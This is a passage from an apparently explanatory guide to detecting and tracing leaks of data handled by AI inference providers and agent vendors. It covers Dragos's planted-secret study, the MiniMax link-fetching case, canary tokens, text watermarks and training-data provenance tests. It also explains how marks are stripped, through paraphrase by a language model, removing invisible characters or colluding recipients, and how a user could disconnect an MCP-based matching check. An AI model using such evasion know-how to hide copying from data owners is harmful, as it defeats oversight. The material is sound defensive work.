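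Each secret went into only one prompt, so Dragos could trace any use of it to that prompt, and from there to the model, the privacy setting and the router, such as OpenRouter, that had forwarded the prompt.

The team also tried to find out which companies handled a request along the way. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its IP address and the time. Dragos also sent requests with small deliberate errors. A router that gets an error message from the next system wraps it in a message of its own, so the reply Dragos received showed the whole chain. Moore called this "something like traceroute for AI inference", after a tool that lists the computers between two points on the internet. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred of them included a system it couldn't identify, so a data owner wouldn't know which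 company to ask for a retention promise.

### Thefts at three providers

Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which had noticed. The earliest theft dated from the middle of July.

In the largest breach, Dragos had sent about 200 AWS keys to one provider during a few short windows in late October, each key in one request. The attackers took them all, which would be very unlikely if they had been copying only a sample of the provider's traffic. With 200 keys, even an attacker who copied 95% of requests would have about a 1 in 28,500 chance of getting every key. This assumes that Dragos didn't pick the windows after seeing which keys the attackers had used.

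Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attackers were copying requests as they entered the provider's systems. KBY Technologies notes that this is an interpretation and hasn't been confirmed. If correct, it would matter a great deal to customers, because a retention setting can't protect a request that is copied before the provider's software applies the setting.

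In the other two breaches, the stolen data included requests that Dragos had marked for zero data retention (ZDR). Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, quotes Moore as saying, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." The providers were processing real customers' requests at the time, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

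The attackers tested some keys within hours. Unlike link checkers, they listed the accounts' S3 storage, searched the services where AWS customers keep passwords, and tried to switch on hosted AI models and to create their own users so they could return later. In all, they made tens of thousands of AWS requests.

Dragos could also connect two of the breaches, because someone used secrets from both providers together, almost immediately, from a single rented server. The same attacker had probably compromised both. On 1 November this attacker started using ARTEX, the framework for running teams of attacking agents, but only to check that keys it already held still worked. Only a small fraction of the requests contained the name ARTEX or Kali Linux (a version of Linux for security testing), so an investigator who searched the logs for those names would have missed most of the activity.

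### Sellers who logged the prompts

Some prompts leaked without a break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), published by anoni.net, describes an online marketplace where each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. A seller who turns on request logging can read and keep whatever customers send.

Dragos traced some of these sellers to what looked like home internet connections. One person, using a Mac on a home line in France, took the passwords from two prompts and tried to log in to a server as its administrator, typing each attempt by hand. Dragos also found that the operator of one router was sending some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers. The operator later told Dragos that it had stopped.

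If the contract vendor had used such a router, a stranger could have read the firm's contracts without breaking into anything, and neither the firm nor the vendor would have known the stranger was involved.

### The lab that fetched the links

Dragos also reported on a Chinese AI lab that it didn't name in its post. Between July and October, the lab's systems fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. For requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR), the share was about two-thirds, so the privacy settings evidently didn't stop the fetching. The visits usually came two or three days after the request. The same visitor also fetched links from prompts sent to American hosts that resold the lab's models.

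In one case, 24 days after Dragos sent a prompt, someone posted the link from that prompt in a chat on Feishu, a workplace app from ByteDance. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link.

KBY Technologies concludes that whoever shared the link was reading a stored copy of the full prompt, though a stored list of links would have been enough. The people in the chat may have been investigating Dragos's complaint, and may have searched their records for the eight characters and found the rest. That would be a fairly innocent reason for opening the link, but they would still have needed a stored copy to search.

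According to Cornelißen, a large American provider also returned to an old link, as the Chinese companies had. It fetched the secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service. This visit is weaker evidence that someone had kept and read the prompt, because a search service may keep addresses to index them.

### OpenRouter's response

On 21 November OpenRouter began emailing paying customers about requests they had sent to models from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* that the emails listed how many requests each customer had sent, which providers had carried them and over what period. OpenRouter warned that third parties might have read the prompts and the models' answers. In a researcher's tests, someone had opened planted links 40 to 130 hours after the requests finished, but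 nobody had used the planted AWS keys.

The next day, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each a provider's entry point for a particular model. Some of these measures were precautionary. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems, and that it was adapting the researchers' method to keep testing providers. It was also checking network paths for requests that providers forward to third parties.

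By 1 December OpenRouter hadn't named the three providers it removed. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether those providers are the three that Dragos found breached.

OpenRouter also links to notices from three companies, which may or may not be among those two groups. Cornelißen summarises what each reported:

- At Together AI, an AI coding agent accidentally published an access token in a public code repository. Someone used the token to download stored samples of prompts and searched them for credentials.
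- At Phala, an attacker took over a server that was running without its full security protections, and could read requests while the server processed them.
- At Novita, a routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service, where third parties may have read or stored them.

A planted key stolen in any of these ways would set off the same alarm. At Together the thief needed a stored copy, but at Phala the attacker could have taken prompts even if the company had stored none. A data owner who sees only the alarm can't tell whether the provider broke a retention promise or honored it and was hacked.

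### MiniMax's explanation

Dragos's post did not name the Chinese lab. Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) reports that Reuters identified MiniMax as the provider in Dragos's investigation a week later, on 26 November. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) attributes the identification to Moore.

MiniMax had already published an explanation on 24 November, in response to OpenRouter. It said its security monitoring system had extracted links from some requests that other companies forwarded to it, stored them in security logs, and automatically opened some of the links to check for threats. Some of these requests carried the ZDR flag. MiniMax said it had recorded only links and IP addresses, not whole conversations. It had since deleted the links and turned the system off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed.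 In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or responses had reached third parties, apart from the visits to the links.

The News International wrote that MiniMax "admitted the data breach", which goes too far. MiniMax admitted to collecting and opening links.

MiniMax's explanation fits much of the evidence. A security scanner would open links and leave AWS keys alone, which matches the tests in OpenRouter's email. The delay of several days could also fit, because MiniMax described a log of stored links, and a program could have worked through it in batches. 송 cites a different reading by the website Startup Fortune, which argues that the delay suggests someone went back to stored text, because an automatic filter would have opened the links as soon as the prompts arrived. Atlas Cloud, an American provider that had forwarded requests to MiniMax, said MiniMax's explanation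 was consistent with its own findings.

Even if the explanation is true, MiniMax kept part of what customers had sent under a ZDR flag. 송 reports that OpenRouter's definition of ZDR has an exception for essential safety checks, which MiniMax might invoke. Without such an exception, a stored link is an unauthorised copy of an extract, however good the reason for storing it. This would be serious for some customers, because anyone with a private link to a document may be able to open it.

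The explanation also leaves out some of what Dragos saw. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Невідомі отримали доступ до конфіденційних даних користувачів китайського AI-стартапу MiniMax* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report, notes that MiniMax didn't comment on the Feishu chat or on attempts to download private code repositories that Dragos had mentioned in prompts to MiniMax. Those attempts came after the link-fetching stopped on 22 October, and it isn't known who made them or whether they obtained any code. Security scanners don't normally download a customer's repositories, so these attempts are the more worrying events.

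### From an alarm to a named holder

The firm can draw four conclusions from an alarm, and each requires more evidence than the one above it in the table.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Something processed the token | The token is unique and the firm knows everywhere it put it | The firm's own software may have set it off |
| A person or program acted on what the token offered | The kind of use, such as a login | A security tool may have tested the credential |
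| Someone stored a copy | A long delay, or use of a part that the firm never disclosed to the suspect | The copy may contain only the token and not the contract around it |
| A particular party stored it | Control tokens that took other routes and stayed silent | An intruder or subcontractor may have held the copy on that party's systems |

A token's uniqueness depends partly on its length. A random string of 20 lower-case letters and digits has about 10³¹ possible values, so nobody will produce it by chance. The more realistic danger is that the token exists in a second place. Dragos sent each secret out in one request, whereas employees, indexing software and backup systems can all reach a decoy contract on the firm's shared drive. If the firm gave two vendors the same decoy, it would also have to work out which of them had lost it.

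The way a canary token is used shows how much interest a person or program took in the data. Many programs fetch links automatically, so a visit to a link is weak evidence that a person was involved. A login with a planted key is much stronger evidence, and an attempt to create a new user with that key is hard to explain innocently. The person in France who typed passwords by hand was plainly a human reading a prompt. The user agent shouldn't count for much, because whoever runs the program can change it.

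A delay between the agent's work and the alarm shows that the token was stored in the meantime. If the vendor's agent finished on Monday and someone visits the link on Friday, at least the link was kept for four days. Whether that was allowed depends on the vendor's retention terms. A short delay doesn't show that nothing was kept, because thieves often try keys within hours (within ten seconds in the Bedrock thefts) and may keep everything else they took.

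Partial disclosure, as in the Feishu case, is the neatest of these tests and is free. When the firm complains to the vendor, it quotes only the first eight characters of the link. If the rest is 16 random letters and digits, the chance of guessing it in one try is about 1 in 8 × 10²⁴. A later visit to the full link therefore means that somebody looked it up in a copy. The firm has to cut off the vendor's access to the original first, though. Otherwise, a vendor employee could reopen the decoy in the firm's folder and read the link there. Dragos didn't have this problem, because it had no shared folder that the provider could reopen.

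Control tokens help locate the copy. The firm, or a researcher with more resources, sends similar tokens by different routes and checks which ones trigger no alarm. 송 and Компьютерное Обозрение report the pattern found in the MiniMax tests.

| Route of the request | Did someone open the links later? |
|---|---|
| MiniMax model, handled by MiniMax directly | Yes, repeatedly |
| MiniMax model, through a provider that forwarded the request to MiniMax | Yes, repeatedly |
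| MiniMax model, running on another company's own servers | No |
| Another developer's model, through the same providers | No, with one exception |

The third row rules out the model as the cause, and the fourth makes the intermediate providers unlikely causes. Only the routes that ended in MiniMax's cloud produced the regular visits, which came from an internet connection in Singapore. This is good evidence of where the links were stored, which MiniMax later confirmed, but it doesn't show who posted one of them on Feishu. The tests also can't explain the single exception, which could be a leak at another company or an unrelated scanner.

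A firm with one vendor and one alarm won't have a pattern like this. It could prepare by keeping a few similar decoys that no vendor receives. If those go off as well, the leak is probably inside the firm.

### Automated visits that look like theft

Most alarms from links will probably have a dull explanation, and the firm should rule out the common ones before it accuses anyone:

- The agent opened the link during the task.
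- Someone pasted the text into a chat or email, and the program fetched the page to show a preview.
- A malware checker opened the link to see whether it was dangerous. It may do this hours or days later, in batches.
- A search engine or indexing program had saved the address and returned to it.
- A security scanner found a planted key and tested it.
- An employee of the firm clicked the link to see whether the token worked.
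- The token was a hostname with its own security certificate. Certificate authorities list the hostnames they certify in public logs, which many scanners read.

Planting two kinds of token in the same file helps to distinguish theft from other causes of an alarm. Every Dragos prompt contained both links and credentials. Attackers used the keys at the breached providers, whereas in OpenRouter's account of the MiniMax tests, someone opened the links but did not use the keys. If the firm's decoy contract contains a link and a login, a visit to the link alone suggests a scanner, while an attempt to log in suggests a thief.

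To learn what normal fetching looks like, the firm can also send the vendor a harmless test file containing a link before the work starts, and record any visits during the first week. If a visitor with the same IP address and timing later opens the link in a decoy contract, that visit is probably normal fetching too.

The number of false alarms also depends on the number of tokens. If one prompt in 10,000 attracted a stray visit, Dragos would have received about 200 false alarms from its two million prompts, while a firm with 20 decoys would almost certainly receive none. But Dragos could tolerate some false alarms because it was looking for patterns across thousands of visits, whereas the firm may have to decide what to do about a single alarm.

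An automated visit can still reveal a copy. If a scanner opens a link five days after the task ended, the visit may be harmless, but it shows that the vendor broke any promise to keep no data.

### What to do after an alarm

Dragos advises treating any use of a canary credential as an incident. The firm should first save its own evidence, because some of it may soon disappear. This includes the alarm, the token service's records and the access logs for the whole period of the vendor's access, with all times in UTC. The firm shouldn't open the link, since that would add another visit to the record. It should leave the token working, because a second use could show that the holder has moved to another address or begun trying other credentials.

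The firm then looks up the token in its list of seeds to find the one file and the one vendor that received it. It checks the access log for anyone else who opened that file, including its own employees. If the log shows only one read, by the vendor's credential on the day of the task, the copy probably began with that read. A token that was in two places can still alert the firm to copying, but it can't support an accusation against either recipient.

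The firm should revoke the vendor's credential next, or first if someone is actively trying keys, since the attackers in the Dragos study needed only hours. Revoking it stops further reads but doesn't retrieve data already copied, so the firm should assume that the real contracts copied with the decoy are exposed, and use its access log to identify them. Atlas Cloud similarly told its customers to treat every secret they had sent to three MiniMax models as exposed. Cornelißen adds that affected customers should replace their keys and passwords and check the accounts for unusual activity. For contracts, the equivalent is to warn suppliers whose bank details a thief could use to send convincing false invoices.

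Only then should the firm question the vendor, and it should give away as little of the token as it can. Useful questions include:

- Which systems received this file, including those of subcontractors and model providers?
- Does any of them open links or test credentials automatically, and from which IP addresses?
- What did each system store, and when did it delete it?
- Has anyone searched for or opened the stored text since the task ended?

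A customer can check the vendor's answers against the alarm. If the vendor blames a malware checker, it should be able to name the checker's IP addresses, and the address in the alarm should be among them. A malware checker also wouldn't explain a login. MiniMax's statement explains the visits to the links but not the attempted downloads, so a customer who stopped asking after reading it would have missed the more serious part of the case.

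If the vendor says it has fixed the problem, the firm can test the fix before restoring access. OpenRouter likewise required validation before any endpoint could regain its ZDR status. The firm could send a harmless file with a new link and key by the same route, using a credential that opens nothing else. It should then wait at least as long as the original delay. In the MiniMax tests, some visits came 130 hours after the request, so a customer who checked for only the first two days could have wrongly concluded that the fetching had stopped.

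## Tracing a leaked copy to the recipient it was given to

A marked copy, unlike a canary token, never sends an alert. If the firm's contracts turn up on a website or at a competitor, the firm has to obtain the text and use the marks to work out which vendor received that version. Marks therefore can't reveal that a vendor is keeping the contracts in a private backup, but they can be very useful for tracing a copy that surfaces.

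### Seeds and wording that differ by vendor

The simplest mark is a seeded record that only one vendor receives. If the firm hires vendors A, B and C, it can add a different invented supplier to each copy of the folder. A leaked price list that includes the supplier added to A's copy almost certainly came from that copy. Like other seeds, this mark survives translation as long as the supplier's name does.

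A small leak may not include the seed. If someone leaks ten contracts at random from a folder of 400 real ones and one seed, the seed is among them only about 2.5% of the time. With 20 seeds, the chance that at least one leaks rises to about 39%.

The firm can mark every contract by varying the wording slightly between vendors. One vendor's copy might have "30 days" and "Ltd" where another has "thirty days" and "Limited". If there are k places with two possible wordings each, the firm can make 2^k versions, so ten places are enough for 1,024 vendors. Extra places are useful even to a firm with only three vendors, because a leaked page may contain only a few of them.

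The firm has to choose carefully which wording to change, because changing "shall" to "may" in a liability clause would alter the contract's meaning and could make the agent's summary wrong. A supplier's signed copy could also leak, so every vendor's version should differ from the signed one in several places.

### How likely each recipient is to be the source

A leak may contain only real, unmarked contracts, and several vendors may have held them. *Data Leakage Detection* (Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina, 2011) offers a way to compare the suspects. In that paper, "agent" means any person or company that receives data, not an AI agent.

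Their model starts with a single leaked item. Let p be the chance that whoever has the item obtained it independently, for example from the supplier, and let n be the number of recipients who held it. The chance that some recipient leaked it is 1 − p. The model divides this equally among the holders, so each has a chance of (1 − p)/n of being the source. A recipient is innocent only if it leaked none of the items. If the items leaked independently, the chance that recipient i leaked at least part of the leaked set S is:

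P(i leaked | S) = 1 − ∏ (1 − (1 − p)/n)

The symbol ∏ means that the terms in brackets are multiplied together, one for each leaked item that recipient i held.

Suppose three contracts leak and p is 0.2. Vendor A held all three, and vendor B held only one of them.

| Leaked contract | Holders | Chance that A leaked it | Chance that B leaked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | A | 0.8 | 0 |
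| 3 | A | 0.8 | 0 |

The chance that each vendor leaked something is:

- A: 1 − (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.976, or about 0.98
- B: 1 − 0.6 = 0.40

These probabilities add up to more than 1 because both vendors may have leaked something. The figure for B looks high, and it depends heavily on the assumption that each contract leaked separately. Suppose instead that the firm knows only one vendor leaked, that this vendor leaked every one of these contracts it held, and that A and B were equally suspect beforehand. If B were the leaker, the other two contracts must have come from elsewhere, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The probability that B is the leaker then falls to about 4%.

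Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina suggest estimating p by asking someone with similar resources to try to find a sample of such records. For a public phone number, p might be 0.9, so a leak is weak evidence against any recipient. An invented supplier has a p of practically zero, which is why seeds are such strong evidence in the model. The same paper also recommends adding fake records and giving recipients sets of data that overlap as little as possible.

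The formula also assumes that the leak didn't start at the firm. If the firm counts itself as another holder of all three contracts, A's figure falls to 0.74 and B's to 0.27, and the firm's own figure is also 0.74. Marks would distinguish a leak by A from one by the firm, because the firm's staff normally work from the unmarked originals.

### Marks hidden in the characters

A firm that doesn't want to change any words can use steganography, which hides information in something that looks ordinary. Raz and colleagues propose two designs for hiding a 128-bit code in each file's text. They compute the code from the file's identifier and a secret key.

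Mode A marks an existing document in three ways at once:

- It replaces ordinary spaces with one of four similar-looking space characters.
- It inserts invisible characters between the visible ones.
- It replaces some Latin letters with Cyrillic letters that look the same. A Cyrillic letter stands for 1 and a Latin letter for 0.

Mode B writes a new decoy document with GPT-2, a small language model that gives a probability for each possible next word. The program divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals sized to match these probabilities, treats the code as a number in that range, and picks the word whose interval contains the number. Anyone with the same model and settings can reverse the steps and recover the code. Mode B then adds invisible characters and look-alike letters as a backup. It can't mark a real contract because it writes its own text.

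Raz and colleagues tested each method on 100 files. The table gives the percentage of files in which the code survived.

| What happened to the text | Unusual spaces | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters | Choice of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting, or moving line breaks | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Standardising characters, or collapsing spaces | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Removing invisible characters | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
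| Changing look-alike letters back | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Removing everything except basic English characters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Removing punctuation and capitals | 100 | 100 | 8 | 0 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Combining the methods helps because they fail for different reasons. Because of its look-alike letters, Mode A's code survived in every file after a series of ordinary clean-up steps, but it survived in none after steps aimed at hidden marks. Mode B's code survived in 99% of files after the ordinary steps and 97% after the targeted ones. But adding more marks can also do harm. When the researchers added unusual spaces to Mode B, its survival rate after the targeted steps fell from 97% to zero, because removing the spaces also disrupted the text the word decoder needed.

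The last row of the table is the most serious problem for the contract firm. A paraphrase removed every mark, and a summary or translation would almost certainly do the same, since both produce new text. The agent's ordinary work can therefore destroy the marks without anyone intending it. If the vendor keeps and later leaks a table of 400 prices, it won't contain any hidden spaces or letters from the contracts, but it could still contain a seeded supplier.

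Tracing is also harder when only an excerpt leaks. With its length prefix, the code takes up 144 bits. Mode A stores it in the first 72 spaces of a document and in the first 144 letters that have a Cyrillic lookalike, which covers roughly the first 400 characters. It also spreads invisible characters carrying the code across the whole document, so a leaked second page would contain only part of one copy. Repeating the code on every page would help, but it wouldn't protect against a clean-up step that removes that kind of mark everywhere.

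A contract usually names the parties at the start, so look-alike letters there could disrupt an honest agent's work. For example, a search for a supplier might fail because one letter in its name is Cyrillic. The firm should test a marked contract with the agent first, or start the marks after the names.

### Asking AI providers to look for marks

If someone asks a commercial AI service to analyse a leaked copy, the service could check it for marks even if the copy never appears in public. Raz and colleagues designed their codes for this kind of check. A filter at the AI provider would decode incoming text, compare any code it finds with a register, and block the request or alert the owner before the document reaches the model.

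In a test of the filter, experimental ransomware used a language model to choose which of 288 files to exploit. Two of the files contained codes. In a run without the filter, the ransomware encrypted the files it had chosen. In one run with each mode, the filter stopped the attack at the first request that contained a marked file, after about 63 seconds with Mode A and 113 seconds with Mode B. The filter also raised no false alarms in 800 attempts to decode unmarked text. These results are encouraging, but each design was run only once, and the ransomware submitted the text without cleaning it.

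*Husn Canaries* (Hussein and Samy, 2025), published by the security company IOActive, describes a similar scheme for source code. An organisation registers distinctive text that its files already contain, such as internal function names, error messages or file names, instead of adding a code to each file. It can also add invented markers. A central service then compares these patterns with what customers send to AI providers, much as DLP software compares outgoing files with fingerprints of protected ones.

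The proposal would require several things of each provider:

- It calls the service when it indexes a customer's files and again when it handles requests about them.
- It sends either the text or fingerprints computed from the text, along with the file path and a pseudonymous identifier for the user or workspace.
- It carries out the owner's instruction for each match, which can be to do nothing, notify the owner, wait for approval or refuse the request.
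- It keeps the patterns secret from its users and its other customers.

Hussein and Samy describe one use that is close to the contract case. A company gives a contractor code with a planted marker, and an alert after the contract ends suggests that somebody kept the code. If every contractor receives a different marker, the alert also shows whose copy it was. This method would work even if the person uploading the code used a personal account and computer.

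For the contract folder, the firm should ask to be notified of matches rather than have them blocked, because a block would also stop an agent that was only doing its task. The firm should then compare the time of each match with the dates of the task. A match from the vendor's workspace three months after the vendor had promised to delete everything would be good evidence that a copy was kept.

The biggest obstacle is adoption, because a check at one provider misses text that goes to another. Neither scheme covers models that people run on their own computers. Small excerpts may not contain a registered pattern, and programmers may rename the functions that a pattern relies on. If two organisations register overlapping patterns, the provider would have to decide whom to alert without revealing one customer's patterns to the other. Some customers may object to sending their code to a central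 service for comparison, although fingerprints would reduce how much the service receives.

IOActive's prototype doesn't resolve these problems. It connects to the programming tool Claude Code through an MCP server, which sends the project's files to the matching service, but a user could disconnect that server. The prototype shows that matching and blocking can work, but not that the scheme would resist a determined thief, as a check on the provider's own systems might.

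### Answers written from a kept copy

A vendor can also use the contracts without showing them to anyone. For example, it could use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), keeping the contracts in a search index, retrieving passages when another customer asks a question, and having a model write the answer from them. That customer sees a paraphrase, so hidden characters and small wording changes are gone.

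*Rent-a-RAG* (Goultiaev Tolstokorov, Mouratidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a mark that survives this. The paper considers a marketplace where an AI service pays the publisher each time it retrieves a document, and a dishonest service saves the documents to avoid paying again. The method relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text as a point in a space with many dimensions.

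The publisher uses a secret key to choose a direction in the embedding space for each broad group of meanings. A language model then proposes several paraphrases of each sentence, and the program picks one that keeps the meaning but moves the sentence's embedding slightly in the secret direction. The auditor later asks the service questions, matches passages in its answers to the publisher's documents, and measures whether the embeddings of those passages are shifted in the same direction.

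One passage is not enough to prove anything, because the lean is tiny. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, the score of an unmarked passage typically varies by about 0.03 around zero. The average score of 100 independent unmarked passages varies by only about 0.003, so an average lean of 0.01 would be more than three times what chance normally produces.

In the main test, this method detected the reuse in every audit within 23 answers and never wrongly implicated another publisher. It also worked on a benchmark made from clinical, cybersecurity and legal texts. This is the strongest result for marks that must survive paraphrase, and it suggests that Raz and colleagues' zero for paraphrase reflects a limit of their method rather than of marking in general.

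The method would still be awkward for the firm. It rewrites sentences throughout the documents, which few lawyers would accept in a contract, and the auditor must be able to query the service that uses the copy. It was also designed to show whose documents a service used, not who leaked them. The firm could perhaps trace a leak by using a different key for each vendor, but it would then have to keep several reworded versions of every contract.

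Planted facts are easier to use. *Who Stole Your Data?* (2025) combines them with a second mark, a slight preference for words from a secret list. Goultiaev Tolstokorov and colleagues object that normal use may never retrieve a planted document, so a marketplace service that saves only what its customers' questions retrieve might not have a copy. That matters less here because the contract agent has read every file. The firm could open a new account with the vendor, give it no access to the folder, and ask about the invented supplier. A correct answer would show that someone had kept the information, though not where.

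### When the vendor trains on the data

The vendor might also use the contracts to train a model. The model may then be able to reproduce parts of the text, even if the text no longer exists as a file. Researchers test for this by planting text in the training data, as Carlini and colleagues did in 2019. The planted text can be a random string of characters or a few rare words. *ContextLeak* (2025) adapts both kinds to test whether a model reveals private examples placed in its prompt, and adds a third kind, false statements such as "The sun rises from the west".

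Carlini and colleagues also introduced a measure called exposure, which shows how strongly a model favours a planted secret over the alternatives. Suppose the secret is a four-digit code. The tester asks the model how probable it considers each of the 10,000 possible codes in the planted sentence, then ranks them. If the real code has rank r among N possibilities, then:

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r

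Rank 1 gives an exposure of 13.29, the maximum for 10,000 codes, and rank 100 gives 6.64. If the model has learned nothing about the code, the rank is random and the exposure is typically about 1. The measure can therefore detect a trace of the secret even when the model wouldn't produce it in an answer.

Exposure is hard to measure on commercial models because they often don't reveal the probabilities of individual words. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) estimates these probabilities from the text a model produces. On open models, this method worked as well as or better than many that read the probabilities directly.

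The newest results show that a planted secret can leave almost no trace even after heavy use in training. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI studied supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model on pairs of inputs and desired answers. They replaced some of the pairs with planted ones whose desired answers included a secret code. In some training runs the planted inputs also contained the code, and in others the researchers removed it from the inputs. They later hid the code and measured the exposure.

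| Model and task | Code visible in the input | Code removed from the input |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, classifying bank customers' questions | Below 1.2 after 64 repeats | Maximum of 13.29 by 16 repeats |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, working with screenshots | 1.39 after 128 repeats | Maximum of 14.29 by 4 repeats |

When the code was visible in the input, the models learned to copy it instead of memorizing it. When the researchers replaced the code with another, the models nearly always copied the new one.

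This matters for the contract firm because a vendor would probably train on contracts paired with summaries. The invented supplier's name would be in the contract, and often in the summary too, so the model could learn to copy it from the contract. The firm's test might then find nothing even if the vendor trained on all 400 contracts. A planted fact is more likely to leave a trace if the model has to produce it without seeing the contract, for example by answering "When does this supplier's contract renew?" with a date.

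Exposure also depends on when a code appears in training and how often the other planted codes appear. In one experiment with a small model, codes that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.26 when they appeared near the start of training and 6.80 when they appeared near the end. That pattern can reverse if developers shrink the training steps over time, as they often do. In the bank task, codes repeated four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the codes were equally frequent, but reached the maximum when some of the others appeared more often. A low exposure is therefore poor evidence that a vendor didn't train on the data.

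A positive result can be much more convincing. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to hide a mark made of invisible characters in each document. The mark has two parts, a cue and a reply, placed in different passages. A model trained on the documents may produce the reply when given a prompt that contains the cue.

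To limit the risk of a false accusation, the data owner creates K possible marks, puts one chosen at random in the documents and keeps the others unused. The owner then tests the model with all K marks. If the model never trained on the documents, the real mark has at most a 1 in K chance of scoring highest, which is at most 1% with 100 marks.

The method detected training on marked documents in 96.7% of cases, with no false positives. It worked with as few as 40 marked documents, 4% of the training set, and the marks survived six common systems for cleaning training data. The tests used two small models from 2023, and Li and colleagues don't claim that the marks would survive a developer who tries to remove them. Raz and colleagues' tests show that invisible characters are easy to delete. A vendor with many customers might also train on data in which this firm's contracts make up far less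 than 4%.

Several other methods mark the wording instead. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) uses a language model to rephrase each record, guided by a private key. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Sander and colleagues found that a watermark in 5% of the fine-tuning data could leave a very clear statistical trace in the resulting model. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) reports a method that still works when less than 5% of the training text is marked.

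That paper also describes STAMP, an earlier method that suits copies worded differently for each vendor. STAMP compares how well a model predicts the released version of a text with how well it predicts other versions the owner never released. Suppose the firm gave vendor A one of two equally natural versions of each of its 400 contracts. A model that had never trained on them should predict A's version better about 200 times. A count of 240 would be four standard deviations above chance. The firm would need access to the model's probabilities, or a good estimate of them.

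Testing whether a model has learned an invented fact requires only ordinary questions. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) recommends plausible inventions such as "Heritage Pie is from Argentina". Filters are less likely to remove these because they look like normal information, and a model can still recall them when questioned after further training. The firm's invented suppliers are already facts of this kind, so it could ask the vendor's model 20 questions about them, each with four possible answers. A model that guessed would get about five right and would have about a 0.1% chance of getting 12 or more.

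### Recipients who compare their copies

Two vendors who compare their copies can find the marks. They would see that A's folder has a supplier that B's lacks, or that one copy says "Ltd" where the other says "Limited". They could then delete the extra suppliers and mix the two wordings before leaking the result.

Some marks may survive, because two copies usually share some of them. Suppose each contract has 20 places with two possible wordings, and the firm chose between the wordings at random for each copy. A and B will have the same wording in about ten places and won't notice those. If they choose at random in the others, the leaked text will match each of them in about 15 places and an innocent vendor in about ten. That isn't conclusive, since an innocent vendor has about a 2% chance of matching in 15 or more. With 200 places across several contracts, the expected numbers of matches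 are 150 and 100, and it is practically impossible for an innocent vendor to match in 150 by chance.

The firm can apply the same idea to its seeds. With three vendors, it could give one invented supplier to A and B, another to A and C, and a third to B and C. If A and B delete every supplier that appears in only one of their copies, the invented supplier they share remains and identifies them. If A leaks alone, both of A's invented suppliers appear, and no other vendor had both. The design fails if all three vendors work together.

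A vendor can sometimes find the marks without another recipient's help. It can use simple software to detect invisible characters and Cyrillic letters in its own copy, or compare a contract with the supplier's signed version. It could also compare two copies that the firm sent it at different times, so the firm should send a given vendor the same marked version every time. Even then, the vendor can remove small wording changes by having a language model rewrite everything.

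### Copies that pass through a chain of vendors

A mark identifies the company that first received the copy, which may not be the one that leaked it. If vendor A sends the contracts to a subcontractor, a router and a model provider, all four companies have copies with A's marks. An intruder who steals the contracts from any of them gets the same marks.

Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina's formula can be badly misleading. Suppose p is zero and one seed leaks that all four companies held. The formula gives each company a 25% chance of having leaked it, which is reasonable. If three seeds from the same copy leak, each company's figure rises to 58%, and with 20 seeds it rises above 99%. The extra seeds don't help the firm identify which of the four is responsible, because all of them held the same set. The figures rise because the formula treats every seed as a separate leak, although they probably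 all leaked in a single theft.

To trace a leak past vendor A, the firm could require A to give each subcontractor a differently marked copy and to record who received which. This depends on A being honest and able to mark the data without interfering with the work. The firm could also send test files by different routes, as Dragos did, to see which route leaks. Otherwise, the mark identifies which vendor to question, and the firm needs other evidence to trace the leak further.

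Because the firm created A's version, A can argue that the leak came from the firm, or that the firm invented the mark after seeing the leaked text. The firm can answer the first argument by limiting access to the marked version, deleting it once A has received it, and securely storing only the instructions for recreating it. To answer the second, it can do as Li and colleagues do and record a cryptographic commitment to the mark in advance. This short code doesn't reveal the mark but lets anyone check later that the owner hasn't changed it. If the firm lodges the code with a third party before sending the contracts, it can prove that it chose the mark before the leak.

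## Why data loss prevention misses copying through permitted access

Marks and canary tokens only help after someone has copied the data. Data loss prevention (DLP) software is meant to act earlier. It classifies data, monitors a channel the data could leave through, and allows the transfer, blocks it or warns the user. In the contract case, the firm has already approved the transfer, so its DLP has to let the contracts through.

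### How the software classifies data

The simplest method looks for patterns. Most payment card numbers have 16 digits, and the last is a check digit calculated from the others, so a random 16-digit number has a 1 in 10 chance of passing the check. Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes a rule that reports a match with low confidence if a number fits the pattern and passes this check. The confidence is high if a related keyword or an expiry date also appears within 300 characters of the number.

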